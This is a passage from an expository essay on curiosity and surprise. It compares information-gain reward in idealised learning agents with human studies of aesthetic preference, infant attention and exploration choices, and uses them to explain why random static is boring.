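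*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) applies the same reasoning to a much larger set of possible worlds. Its agent explores more often when it expects to learn more. If the agent's initial uncertainty has finite entropy, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so its expected gain goes to zero and it eventually almost stops exploring, even in a world full of noise.

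How quickly a viewer tires of static depends on what they think there is to learn. If they believe that all 10,000 pixels share one unknown chance of being white, the first frame gives as much information as 10,000 tosses of one coin, and the second adds only about half a bit. If they think each pixel might have its own bias, they have 10,000 biases to learn, and even after 1,000 frames they would expect about 7 bits from the next one. A learner with badly chosen hypotheses could therefore study static for a long time even if its calculations were correct.

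### Surprise that changes beliefs

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi used the term "Bayesian surprise" for the change that an observation makes to someone's beliefs. If w(ν) is the weight the observer gave to hypothesis ν beforehand and w(ν|e) the weight after observing e, the formula is

Bayesian surprise = Σ w(ν|e) log [w(ν|e) / w(ν)].

The winning number in a fair lottery with a million tickets has a surprisal of about 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is close to zero because no one changes their mind about how lotteries work. When an observation had a probability of p beforehand, Bayes' rule can multiply a hypothesis's weight by at most 1/p. Bayesian surprise therefore never exceeds surprisal, so an observer can't learn much from a result with little surprisal.

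Schmidhuber reports that Baldi and Itti showed in 2005 that this measure explained some patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier approaches. This is evidence that belief change influences where people look. It is weaker evidence about what people enjoy, since they also look at things they dislike.

Researchers working on idealised agents made belief change a goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that has no outside reward and aims only to explore its world completely. The 2011 versions sought entropy, so noise distracts them. Orseau and colleagues proved that their 2013 agent, which seeks information gain instead, doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

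We can see why noise has no value to this agent from the way it updates its beliefs. After an observation e, the new weight of each hypothesis is

new weight = old weight × (probability of e under that hypothesis) / (average probability of e under all hypotheses).

Once the agent is sure that a screen shows random symbols with known frequencies, every hypothesis it still takes seriously gives the next symbol the same probability. The fraction is then 1 whichever symbol appears, so the weights don't change and the reward is zero. If some of these hypotheses still give different probabilities, the agent has a reason to watch, but only until it learns which is right.

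Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), compared entropy-seeking agents with an agent that sought information gain in small grid worlds. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward at random, with a probability of three in four. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because it was the only source of unpredictability left, while the agent that sought information gain moved on.

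How much the agent gained from moving on depended on what it had left to learn. In one version it knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, and it explored only slightly more than the other agents. In another version it was also uncertain about the walls and the number of dispensers. There it explored considerably more than the other agents, and in one run it discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

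*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* treats the knowledge-seeking agents and a curious agent from 1995 as having the same motivation. Information gain is also useful outside the study of curiosity. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) describes its use in Bayesian experimental design, where scientists choose the experiment from which they expect to learn most. A good experiment has a result that the scientist can't predict but that would settle something. Tossing a coin that everyone knows to be fair is a poor experiment because the result is unpredictable but settles nothing.

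### When learning produces an inverted U

Learning explains why static is boring, but it doesn't always produce a Wundt curve. Suppose a source's current surprisal has a reducible part and an irreducible part, and each exposure removes a fraction r of the reducible part. The learning progress from one exposure is then r times the reducible part, so the shape of a graph of progress against surprisal depends on which sources are plotted.

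If every source is lawful and equally easy to learn, all of the surprisal is reducible. Progress is then r × s, which rises in a straight line with no hump, so the most surprising source is the most interesting. If every source is noise with known frequencies, progress is zero at every level of surprisal, so there is again no hump.

A hump appears if the more surprising sources also tend to be noisier. Suppose the reducible share falls steadily from all of the surprisal at 0 bits to none of it at 8 bits. If each exposure removes half of what is reducible, progress is

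½ × s × (1 − s/8) = s(8 − s)/16.

This is the same inverted-U reward h that makes an agent keep rolling a 16-sided die. The formula correctly describes the average source in such a world, but it is wrong about the die, whose 4 bits are all irreducible. It gives the die the maximum value of 1, while the die's actual learning progress is 0. A lawful sequence with the same surprisal would give progress of 2. An agent that used the curve as a substitute for progress would be relying on a correlation that fails in some cases, including the die.

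Difficulty can produce the same shape without any noise. A beginner may learn quickly from simple material and not at all from advanced material, even though both are lawful. If the fraction r falls linearly from a half at 0 bits to zero at 8 bits, progress is again s(8 − s)/16. The right-hand end of the curve is then material the observer can't learn yet.

An inverted U in people's ratings is therefore compatible with both Berlyne's explanation and Schmidhuber's. If the experimenter made the stimuli more complex by adding randomness, both explanations predict that interest will fall at the highest levels of complexity. If the experimenter added structure that people can learn, Berlyne's explanation still predicts a fall, while Schmidhuber's predicts that interest will keep rising until the structure becomes too hard to learn in the time available.

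### What people expect to need

People can't learn everything, so even something learnable may not be worth the effort. Dubey and Griffiths start from this problem in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*. They imagine an agent that will meet some things again and be rewarded for responding to them correctly. The agent should explore whatever adds most to its expected future reward.

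Let h now be the number of times the agent has met a thing, γ how quickly the agent can learn about it, and p the chance of meeting it in future. The agent's confidence that it knows the right response grows with each meeting, quickly at first and then more slowly:

confidence = 1 − e^(−γh).

The value of one more meeting is p times the rate at which confidence is growing, and Dubey and Griffiths equate this with curiosity:

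curiosity = p × γ × e^(−γh).

If past encounters don't predict future ones, p doesn't depend on h. Curiosity is then highest for things the agent has never encountered, and falls with each encounter. If the things it has encountered often are the ones it will encounter again, p is proportional to h, and curiosity is proportional to γ × h × e^(−γh). Curiosity is then zero for unknown things, rises to a peak at h = 1/γ and falls after that. At the peak, confidence is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, whatever the learning rate.

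The same agent can therefore prefer high uncertainty in one environment and middling uncertainty in another. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who is probably more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If that person is about to move to Kakamega for a job, the preference may reverse, although neither place's weather has become more or less surprising. They report that experiments on people confirmed the model's predictions. Curiosity followed an inverted U when past and future were related, and people preferred the least familiar option when they weren't.

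These results count against a fixed peak, but they don't imply that noise is attractive. The learning rate γ multiplies everything else in the formula, so an agent that can't learn to predict a source at all has zero curiosity about it in both environments. But curiosity depends on the agent's own estimate of γ. Someone who believed that a screen of static contained a coded message could be very curious about it, especially if the message might be useful.

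### Static as one unchanging thing

The remaining explanation concerns what people perceive. We can divide the surprisal of an exact frame into two parts:

−log₂ p(frame) = −log₂ p(static) − log₂ p(frame | static).

The first term is the surprisal of seeing static at all, and the second is the surprisal of seeing this particular frame, given that it is static. After a few seconds the viewer is almost certain that the next frame will be static, so the first term is near zero. The second is 10,000 bits, but the viewer takes in almost none of them.

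A coarse description of static, such as its average brightness, is reliable because the pixels are random. If each of 10,000 pixels is black or white with equal probability, the share of white pixels is between 49% and 51% in about 95% of frames. A viewer who registers only the average brightness sees nearly the same grey every time. Adding pixels makes the average brightness steadier, even though the exact frame becomes more surprising.

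Under this explanation, people might be as drawn to surprise as the agents that get stuck in front of the noisy television, and tire of static only because they don't perceive it in enough detail. An agent rewarded for surprisal would also leave if it recorded only "static" or "not static". Similarly, Aslanides and colleagues note that a noisy tile traps entropy-seeking agents only if it produces enough different observations that each is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring.

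A coarse description accounts for how much surprise reaches the viewer, but we still need a theory of how the viewer values that surprise to explain why predictable things are boring. If Berlyne's theory is right, static belongs at the low-surprise end of the Wundt curve, next to the blank wall, and people's boredom with it isn't evidence that they dislike strong surprise. If Schmidhuber's is right, static is boring whether we describe it by its exact frames or by its grey average, because neither leaves anything to learn.

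### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts for three displays. The predictions in the last column assume that people like surprise and find static dull only because their perception is coarse.

| Display | Strong surprise is unpleasant | Only learning is rewarding | People see static coarsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large squares, each black or white at random | Pleasant while it stays arousing | Boring once the viewer has learned that it is random | Interesting, unlike full static |
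| Full static for a long time | Unpleasant, then perhaps pleasant after habituation | Slightly interesting at first, then neutral | Boring almost from the start |
| Familiar pictures in random order | Pleasant at moderate surprisal, unpleasant at high surprisal | Boring once the viewer has learned that the order is random | Interesting for as long as the viewer tells the pictures apart |

The four squares carry 4 bits per frame, and people can easily see all four. If viewers soon found them as dull as a blank screen, that would support the learning explanation. Continued interest would count against it, unless the viewers still suspected a pattern. An experimenter could test for this by telling some viewers in advance that the squares are random. Those viewers should lose interest sooner if the learning explanation is right, but the information would make little difference if people were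 responding to the flicker itself.

For long exposure, the experimenter would have to distinguish dislike from indifference. A viewer who wants to stop watching static may be distressed by it or may have nothing to gain from it. Offering a blank screen as the alternative would help separate the two. Berlyne's explanation predicts a clear preference for the blank screen at the start, while the learning explanation predicts hardly any preference once the viewer knows what static is like. The timing would also help. Any interest that comes from learning about simple noise should fade early, because the expected information gain from each toss of a coin of unknown bias falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 23 tosses.

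Random pictures are the most useful of the three because people can't easily reduce them to a grey average. The pictures should be emotionally neutral and already familiar to the viewers, since an unfamiliar photograph contains plenty to learn even when its position in the sequence is random. With 16 pictures, each carries 4 bits. To raise the surprisal without adding unfamiliar material, the experimenter could show three different pictures side by side from a set of 52, which gives 132,600 possible arrangements and about 17 bits per arrangement. Asking viewers now and then what they had just seen would show whether they were still taking in the separate pictures or had begun to see only "more pictures".

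A second group could see the same 16 pictures in an order that follows a discoverable rule. At first the two sequences would be equally surprising. If people enjoy learning, the group with the rule should stay interested until they have mastered it, and the group with the random order should give up earlier. If people enjoy moderate surprise for its own sake, the random order should hold attention longer than the rule-based one, because it never becomes predictable.

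## Rating experiments: do people like moderate complexity best?

In most tests of the Wundt curve, people look at pictures or listen to short pieces of music and rate how much they like each one, and often how complex they find it. The researcher then plots the ratings against complexity and checks whether liking peaks at moderate complexity.

Even if people like moderately complex pictures best, that doesn't show how they feel about noise. A complex picture may have a lot of organised detail, like the front of a cathedral, or its parts may be scattered at random. So to interpret each experiment, we need to know what its most complex items were.

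### How often the hump appears

Berlyne's experiments in the 1960s established complexity as a main influence on how interesting and pleasing people find a pattern, according to *Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016). In the same decade, Paul Vitz played people sequences of tones with different amounts of variation and found that pleasantness peaked at an intermediate amount. Later work used long questionnaires in which, Marin and colleagues explain, participants scored each item on descriptive scales such as complexity, evaluative scales such as pleasantness, and scales for their own state, such as tension. The answers overlapped so much that two or three dimensions could summarize them, typically hedonic tone, arousal and complexity.

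Later results are mixed. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* lists results in which liking peaked at moderate complexity for random shapes, language sequences and drawings of house fronts, but rose steadily with complexity for snowflakes.

The evidence from music looks more favourable to Berlyne. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert sorted 57 studies from the previous 115 years and judged 50 compatible with the curve, five mixed and two incompatible. Their standard of compatibility was generous, and the count is weaker evidence than it seems, for reasons given below. In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, they report their own experiment, in which 94 people heard five pieces in a range of styles, ten times each over three weeks. Liking rose and then fell as complexity or unusualness increased, but rose steadily with familiarity.

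Marin and colleagues suspected that the choice of rating word might explain some of the disagreement. They showed 206 women photographs of everyday scenes, cartoon versions of the same photographs, and paintings, 96 of each, for five seconds each. Another 77 women, none of them musicians, heard 92 musical excerpts of 15 seconds. Each participant rated complexity and only one of beauty, pleasantness or liking. The table gives the correlation, from −1 to 1, between complexity and each of these ratings. The correlations for paintings and music are adjusted for how familiar the items were.

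| Stimuli | Beauty | Pleasantness | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes and cartoons | no clear relation | no clear relation | no clear relation |
| Paintings | rises (0.26) | falls slightly (−0.16) | no clear relation |
| Music | inverted U | falls (−0.26) | rises (0.29) |

Only ratings of musical beauty followed the Wundt curve. For the same excerpts, ratings of pleasantness fell as complexity increased, while ratings of liking rose. The conclusion therefore depends on which of the three words people were asked to rate. None of the stimuli was random, so the experiment doesn't show whether people like noise.

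Berlyne's claim that complexity raises arousal held up better. More complex items were more arousing in every condition, and for music the correlation was above 0.85. According to Marin and colleagues, studies that fail to find a preference for moderate complexity still tend to find this link. Whether people enjoy the arousal varies.

Berlyne also expected very high complexity to be unpleasant. *Structure of Musical Dislikes*, a study of why people in several countries dislike certain genres, found no significant relation between how complex people found a genre and how strongly they disliked it. Participants rated electronica, metal, rap and techno as the most complex. All of these genres are highly organised, and most have a regular beat.

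### Several things called complexity

Marin and Leder summarise an analysis by Marcos Nadal and colleagues that separates three ways of making a picture more complex. Adding elements tends to increase its beauty. Disorganising the elements tends to reduce its beauty, or to produce a U-shaped curve in which people like moderate levels least. Changing the symmetry produces an inverted U, in which they like moderate levels most. A study that varies all three together could therefore find almost any relationship between complexity and beauty.

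Even with simple patterns, the result can depend on how complexity is measured. Friedenberg and Liby (2016), in *Perceived beauty of random texture patterns*, filled square grids with increasing numbers of elements. In their first experiment, the grid had 100 cells, of which between 10% and 100% were full. Beauty ratings formed an inverted U against density. They also rose with the size of the compressed image file and the total length of the edges, but not with the number of separate blocks. *A preference for some types of complexity*, a comment that reanalyses the data, attributes these mixed results to psychologists' loose use of "complexity" for conflicting notions.

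Density is a poor measure of surprise, so the hump in liking against density doesn't clearly support Berlyne. There is only one way to fill all 100 cells, so a full grid carries no information. If the elements are placed entirely at random, a grid with ten full cells carries about 44 bits and one with 50 carries about 96. The patterns near the top of the hump were therefore among the most random in the set. By this measure, people preferred more random patterns, at least when the alternatives were a nearly empty grid and a nearly full one.

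### Opposite tastes behind one curve

Researchers usually average all participants' ratings before drawing the curve. *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (2020), for example, reports an experiment in which 20 people rated 48 butterfly outlines for novelty, complexity and beauty. The outlines' average beauty ratings followed an inverted U when plotted against the sum of their average novelty and complexity ratings. The averages could follow this curve even if none of the 20 people liked the outlines in the middle of the range best.

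Güçlütürk and colleagues tested this possibility directly. They used a program to make 144 grey images by placing circles, hexagons, squares or triangles at random without overlap. The program placed smaller and smaller shapes until they covered 55% of the image or there were 5,000 of them. Thirty people saw each image for one second and rated how much they liked it on a nine-point scale, then went through the set again to rate complexity. The researchers also measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the complexity ratings.

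The averaged ratings formed an inverted U. Güçlütürk and colleagues then used a program to sort people into groups with similar ratings, and two groups fitted best. One group of 20 people liked the images less as complexity rose, while the other group of 10 liked them more. The two groups agreed about which images were complex. A model with a separate straight line for each group fitted the ratings much better than a model with one inverted U for everybody. The researchers concluded that averaging can produce an inverted U that doesn't describe any individual.

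They are right about the averages, but averaging two straight lines can't produce a hump. In their model, liking changes by about −0.29 for each unit of complexity in the larger group and by +0.43 in the smaller. The average over all 30 people is −0.045, which gives a nearly level straight line. The hump must therefore come from bends in the groups' own curves, which the straight lines leave out. Perhaps the people who preferred simple images were indifferent to complexity until it became high. The researchers didn't compare their model with one that had both groups and bends. They also used the same liking ratings to form the groups and to test the model, which favored the two-line model.

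Other experiments find the same division of tastes. In *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder*, the researchers randomised the squares of a checkerboard, and the directions of lines in a regular array, in steps of 10%. Most participants favoured either the ordered or the randomised versions. So some people like randomness, at least in a small pattern they can take in at a glance. Musical training seems to matter as well. In *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords*, Witek, Matthews and colleagues found that the two groups responded differently to harmonic complexity.

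Spehar and Wilde (2026), in *Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference for Images*, made images by filtering noise. They started with random pixels and strengthened the coarse features relative to the fine ones. The spectral slope measures how much stronger they are. At a slope of zero the image is white noise, and as the slope increases it looks more like cloud. They used four slopes from 0.75 to 2.25, so even their roughest images were smoother than white noise. The 89 participants whose answers they kept rated these grey images, along with outlines and silhouettes derived from them.

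Average liking on a seven-point scale rose from 2.95 for the roughest images to 3.49 at a slope of 1.75, then stayed level at 3.47 for the smoothest. Complexity ratings fell across the whole range, but liking did not really decline at the simple end, so there was no hump. The kind of image and its slope together accounted for 54.5% of the variation in complexity ratings but only 4.6% of the variation in liking, so people agreed much more about what was complex than about what was nice to look at. Spehar and Wilde classed 53 people as preferring smoother images and 36 as preferring rougher ones. But they got these counts by fitting a straight line to each person's ratings, which would have put even someone who liked the middle best into one of the two groups.

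### Patterns from order to white noise

*Beauty and structural complexity* (2019) covers the full range of complexity, up to white noise. In a large survey, people sorted two sets of computer-generated random images by preference, and they liked the images with intermediate entropy best. Preference therefore followed an inverted U, with something like a still frame of static at the high-entropy end, as Berlyne's theory requires.

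The same work also suggests a different reading, because preferences followed the complexity that remained after blurring away the fine noise. Suppose a computer averages static over blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. About 95% of the blocks will be between 40% and 60% white, so the whole image becomes an almost even grey, which compresses to a very small file. By that measure, white noise is nearly as simple as the blank wall. People's low ratings of it can then be explained without an aversion to strong surprise, as the previous section suggested for viewers who see static as grey fuzz.

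*Multiscale structural complexity as a quantitative measure of visual complexity* distinguishes two kinds of complexity. Informational complexity, which researchers usually measure, is greatest for complete randomness. "Effective" complexity is closer to what people ordinarily mean by the word, and is greatest somewhere between order and randomness. The paper suggests rechecking older studies using effective complexity, to see whether liking still peaks at moderate levels. If liking simply rises with effective complexity, a plot of liking against entropy will still show a peak in the middle.

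People's favorite images in *Beauty and structural complexity* were random too. They had visible blobs and edges, but no one could have predicted where these would appear in the next image. A television showing an endless series of such images would be as impossible to learn as one showing static. Disliking white noise therefore doesn't protect people from every noisy television, much as the inverted-U reward didn't protect an agent from a 16-sided die.

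White noise is hard to see in detail, so small random patterns make a better test. Krpan and van Tilburg (2022), in *The Aesthetic Quality Model*, asked 193 people to rate 45 black-and-white patterns, each a six-by-six grid with 12 black squares. Participants rated complexity and randomness separately, and the researchers explained randomness as the lack of any underlying order. Beauty rose with complexity and fell with randomness, and complexity added about twice as much beauty to orderly patterns as to random ones.

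The results were starker with objective measures. Krpan and van Tilburg measured complexity by counting the corners in a pattern, and randomness by how far the pattern lacked a few strong repeating waves. Extra corners raised beauty ratings for the more orderly patterns but made no difference for the more random ones. The favourite patterns were both complex and orderly, a combination the Wundt curve can't represent because it has only one axis for describing a pattern.

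These viewers could see every square clearly, so they could hardly have mistaken a random pattern for grey fuzz, and they still found it less beautiful. Coarse perception therefore can't be the only reason people dislike randomness. The result doesn't contradict Friedenberg and Liby's, because their grids varied in density as well as randomness. When the number of black squares is fixed, people prefer an orderly arrangement to a random one.

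In *Relating Objective Complexity, Subjective Complexity, and Beauty in Binary Pixel Patterns*, Nath, Brändle and colleagues (2024) found much the same with 80 people. They generated the patterns with cellular automata, simple rules that turn each pixel black or white according to its neighbours. Beauty ratings rose with rated complexity and fell with disorder, and they concluded that there is beauty in complexity "as long as there is sufficient order".

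These two studies fit Schmidhuber's idea that people enjoy patterns they can find, but they don't prove it. Krpan and van Tilburg offer another explanation, that people see complex order as a sign of skill and creativity, whereas anyone could scatter squares at random. Their later experiments manipulated these impressions of quality, and the results supported this explanation. Effort could also matter. *Less is more* links liking to how little energy the visual system uses to process an image, and proposes that the inverted U comes from a balance between the benefits of stimulation and this energy use. Grzywacz and Aleem (2022) are more cautious about any single rule. Their review, *Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?*, finds that people tend to resist too much entropy but differ greatly in how much information they prefer.

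### Random tones

Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with sound in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*. They built sequences of 800 tones from a set of ten. In the simplest kind, one pattern of ten tones repeated 80 times. In the middle kind, each pattern played four times before a new one replaced it. In the random kind, the order of the ten tones changed every time. The average surprisal of the three kinds was 0.35, 1.87 and 3.5 bits per tone, according to a computer model that learned each sequence as it played.

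The random sequences were partly predictable. Each block of ten contained every tone once, so a listener who remembered the first nine would know the tenth. A listener with perfect memory would face an average of 2.18 bits of uncertainty per tone, compared with 3.32 if the tones were drawn independently.

Thirty-two people rated how likeable, interesting and predictable the sequences were. Liking didn't differ between the three kinds of sequence. People found the random and changing sequences about equally interesting, and both more interesting than the repeating one. Neither liking nor interest showed a clear hump. People also rated the random sequences as no less predictable than the changing ones, although their surprisal under the model was nearly twice as high.

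Bellmann and colleagues even say that listeners found the random sequences more predictable than the changing ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.175), so that reading is shaky. Their explanation is still a good one. They call the random tones "predictably unpredictable" and compare them to rain, in which no one can time the drops but the sound as a whole stays the same. The tones came at 40 per second, which must have made them hard to hear individually, so the test resembles full static more than four large flickering squares. It suggests that people can lose track of surprise when it comes fast enough, but it doesn't show how they would feel about random tones slow enough to follow.

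### Surprise inside real music

Studies of composed music can separate how uncertain a listener should be about the next chord (the entropy of a good prediction) from how surprising the chord is when it arrives. A single complexity score combines the two. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, calculated both for chords from American pop songs and asked listeners how pleasant the chords were. Listeners gave high ratings to surprising chords when they could feel sure of what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they had little idea what was coming.

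beim Graben (2025), in *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*, who later modelled these ratings, describes them as a matter of cadences in Western tonal music. Cadences are the conventional chord progressions that bring a phrase to a close. Even the most surprising chords in the experiment were surprising against a background of rules that the listeners knew.

Uniform noise can't supply either of the pleasant combinations. Sixteen equally likely chords, for example, would always give 4 bits of uncertainty followed by 4 bits of surprise, so a listener would never be sure of the next chord and hear a different one, or be unsure and hear an unsurprising one. Uneven noise can supply the first combination. The bent coin from earlier has low entropy but occasionally lands tails, which is very surprising. If the finding extended beyond songs, people might enjoy the occasional tail, even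 though there is nothing more to learn from it.

Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, did find an inverted U. In two studies, with 43 and 27 people, liking peaked at middle levels of both average surprisal and entropy. Listeners also preferred more predictable music when the context was more uncertain. Gold and colleagues connect this preference with the reward of learning, since a predictable note in an uncertain passage helps the listener work out what is going on. The results are good evidence for the inverted U in real music, but they have little bearing on noise because even the most complex stimuli were music.

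### The narrow-range defence

Supporters of the Wundt curve argue that a study may find no hump because its stimuli cover too narrow a range of complexity. Liking would only rise with complexity if all the stimuli were simple enough to lie to the left of the peak, and would only fall if they were all complex enough to lie to the right. The inverted-U reward from earlier, h(s) = s(8 − s)/16, illustrates how much the range can matter.

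| Surprisal of the stimuli | Values of h | What the experimenter would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.44, 0.75, 0.94 | Liking rises |
| 3, 4 and 5 bits | 0.94, 1, 0.94 | Hardly any effect |
| 5, 6 and 7 bits | 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 | Liking falls |

The defence is reasonable, since a study that covers only one side of a peaked curve will show a slope. But it allows a rise, a fall, a hump and a weak effect all to count as support, which leaves a U as about the only result that could refute the theory. Chmiel and Schubert built this defence into their review by using a "segmented" inverted U, which counts a study as compatible if its results match part of the curve. We therefore can't assume that all 50 of their compatible studies found a hump.

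In a related complaint, Forsythe, Street and Helmy (2016) say in *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity* that Berlyne's theory predicts poorly because no one can determine where the turning point lies. If researchers locate it only after seeing the ratings, they can always place it outside the range of complexity that a failed study tested.

The argument is more convincing when another experiment has already found the peak. Spehar and Wilde, for example, found that discomfort ratings fell steadily as images became smoother. An earlier study with a wider range of slopes had found a bend, so they suggest that their study may have covered only a straight stretch of the same curve. Repeating their experiment with the wider range would test this.

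An experimenter can also rule out this defence by including both a blank screen and white noise, since no image has less entropy than a blank screen and none has more than white noise with all pixel values equally likely. *Beauty and structural complexity* comes close to this and found a hump. For music, Chmiel and Schubert, in *Emptying rooms*, found few studies of pieces with extreme levels of complexity or unfamiliarity. In those few, liking tended to stay near the bottom of the scale however often people heard the music, whereas Berlyne would expect repetition to increase liking.

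A wide range doesn't settle where the peak is, however. The narrow-range defence assumes that the peak is fixed, but Krpan and van Tilburg point out that people judge a pattern's beauty against the others they have seen. If so, adding white noise to a set might make the next most complex images look simpler by comparison and shift the peak towards them.

### What a brief rating leaves out

Güçlütürk and colleagues showed each image for one second. Marin and colleagues allowed five seconds for a picture and 15 for a piece of music. Looking longer may not change ratings much at first, since work that Güçlütürk and colleagues cite found similar ratings after one second and after five. But even five seconds with a picture is very different from the situation of an agent that has watched a thousand frames of static and must decide whether to watch another.

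Someone who rates a still picture of noise judges a single outcome, with no next frame to predict. With a noisy television, a person could quite like one frame and be sick of the whole display within a minute. A person who gives static two points out of seven also doesn't have to give up anything to do so, and we don't learn whether they would rather look at static or at a blank wall.

Repetition has been studied more often, with conflicting results. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings tend to drop when people rate the same things repeatedly, but people tend to like something more when they encounter it several times before rating it. This difference in task may explain the conflict. When Gold and colleagues played the same excerpts seven times, liking fell, but people still preferred intermediate complexity.

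All of these studies repeated the same item, so people could get to know it, but static never repeats. Spehar and Wilde come closer to testing static because they never showed the same image twice. Each participant rated three different examples of every type of filtered noise, and liking didn't change from the first to the third. Discomfort rose by about a third of a point over a block of 48 images. Three examples are too few to show whether people would eventually get bored, and participants couldn't leave a type of image they were tired of.

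People's ratings can also fail to match their own behaviour. Before rating the tone sequences, participants in Bellmann and colleagues' study could move freely between spots on the floor that switched the sounds on and off. They spent more time with some kinds of sequence than with others, but rated their liking for all three kinds about the same.

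## Choice experiments: do people avoid what they cannot learn?

Choice experiments either let people leave whenever they like and record how long they stay, or offer them something random and something learnable and count how often they pick each. In most of them, people spend less time on what they can't learn. In an important exception published in 2025, adults kept going back to a part of a maze where everything happened at random.

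### Infants who look away

Infants can't rate pictures, but they look away when they lose interest. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven or eight months animations of a box that opened and closed every two seconds. Some boxes held a toy nearly every time they opened, some almost never, and others about half the time. An animation ended when the infant looked away for a second.

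The researchers calculated the surprisal of each opening for an ideal observer who starts with no idea how often the toy appears and learns by counting. If the toy has appeared four times in a row, this observer gives a fifth appearance a probability of 5/6, so its surprisal is 0.26 bits. An empty box would have a surprisal of 2.58 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits. The effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.049). It was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes.

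These results form a Wundt curve when plotted as attention. But they don't show that infants avoid noise, because the most surprising events came from orderly boxes. After a toy has appeared ten times in a row, finding the box empty carries 3.58 bits of information. A box that is full or empty at random, with equal probability, averages about 1 bit, and no other single box averages more. The most random box was therefore closest to the infants' preferred level and should have held their attention best.

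We can't tell how long an infant would have kept watching a random box, because the animations stopped after a minute, or about 30 openings. Kidd and colleagues also discarded the trials in which the infant was still watching at that point (2.4% in the first experiment and 5.4% in the second). Any infants who kept watching a random box until the end would have been in those trials.

Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011), in *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain'*, compared two very similar sets of words, one that infants can learn to sort into classes and one that they can't. Thirty 17-month-olds from mainly English-speaking homes heard Russian nouns. Feminine nouns took the endings *-oj* and *-u*, and masculine nouns took *-ya* and *-yem*. Half the infants heard a set in which some feminine stems ended in *k* and some masculine stems in *tel*, which gave an extra clue to the classes. Earlier research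 had found that infants of this age could work out the two classes with the clue but not without it.

The infants looked at a checkerboard while the words played, and the experiment ended when their looking time fell below half its initial level. Infants who heard the clue lasted 150 seconds on average, compared with 84 seconds for those who didn't.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 30 other infants to check whether the first group just liked the repeated *k* and *tel*. The learnable set kept the clue but swapped the masculine and feminine endings. The unlearnable set mixed the original words with the swapped ones. It also contained *k* and *tel*, but they no longer predicted the ending, because any stem could take any ending. Infants listened to the learnable set for 115 seconds and the unlearnable set for 64. In both experiments, they listened to the unlearnable words for about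 56% as long as the learnable ones.

The unlearnable words in the first experiment did follow a rule, but the infants couldn't find it, much as Schmidhuber's digit-counting learner can't find the rule behind pi. An agent rewarded for prediction error would have kept listening because its predictions would have kept failing, but the infants left early. Coarse perception probably doesn't explain why they left, since both groups heard the same kind of words. The timing also fits the learning explanation. In the earlier research, infants needed about 150 seconds of the learnable words before showing any sign of having learned the classes, which is roughly how long infants chose to listen to them here.

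The second experiment is weaker than the first. The mixed set had twice as many words, so it was more complex as well as unlearnable, and Berlyne's theory could explain why infants left it sooner. Another 23 infants cried or became fussy before finishing, although they were split fairly evenly between the two conditions.

### One random task among four

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food they liked. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered. In the third, both mattered. In the last, the computer chose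 the food at random, so it was impossible to learn to predict it.

After 15 compulsory turns with each family, everyone had 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. The table shows how each group divided its turns.

| Monster family | Told to learn for a test | No goal |
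|---|---|---|
| One feature, which decides the food | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one of which matters | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both of which matter | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

If people had picked families blindly, each family would have received 25% of the turns. People without a goal chose the random family about that often (23%), so they neither avoided it nor sought it out. People who expected a test chose it more than any other family, spending an average of 92 turns on it (37%). Since everyone had the same number of turns, these percentages are also the average share of each group playing with the random family at a given moment. They don't show how many people stayed with it throughout.

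The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Someone told to learn about all four families will assume that each can be learned, and will work hardest on the one they keep getting wrong. In Schmidhuber's theory, too, an observer has to judge from experience whether more study is worthwhile, and can be wrong.

The people without a goal provide a better test of curiosity. An agent rewarded for surprisal would learn the three rules and then spend all its remaining turns on the random family, the only one it still couldn't predict. An agent rewarded for learning would leave that family early. On average, people did neither. They favoured the easiest family, which suggests that they also enjoyed being right.

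To see what drove individuals, Ten and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of each family depended on two quantities:

appeal = *a* × recent success + *b* × recent progress.

Recent success was the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family. Recent progress was the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights *a* and *b* could differ from person to person. This model fitted 71% of the people expecting a test, and 74% of the others, better than versions with only recent success or only recent progress.

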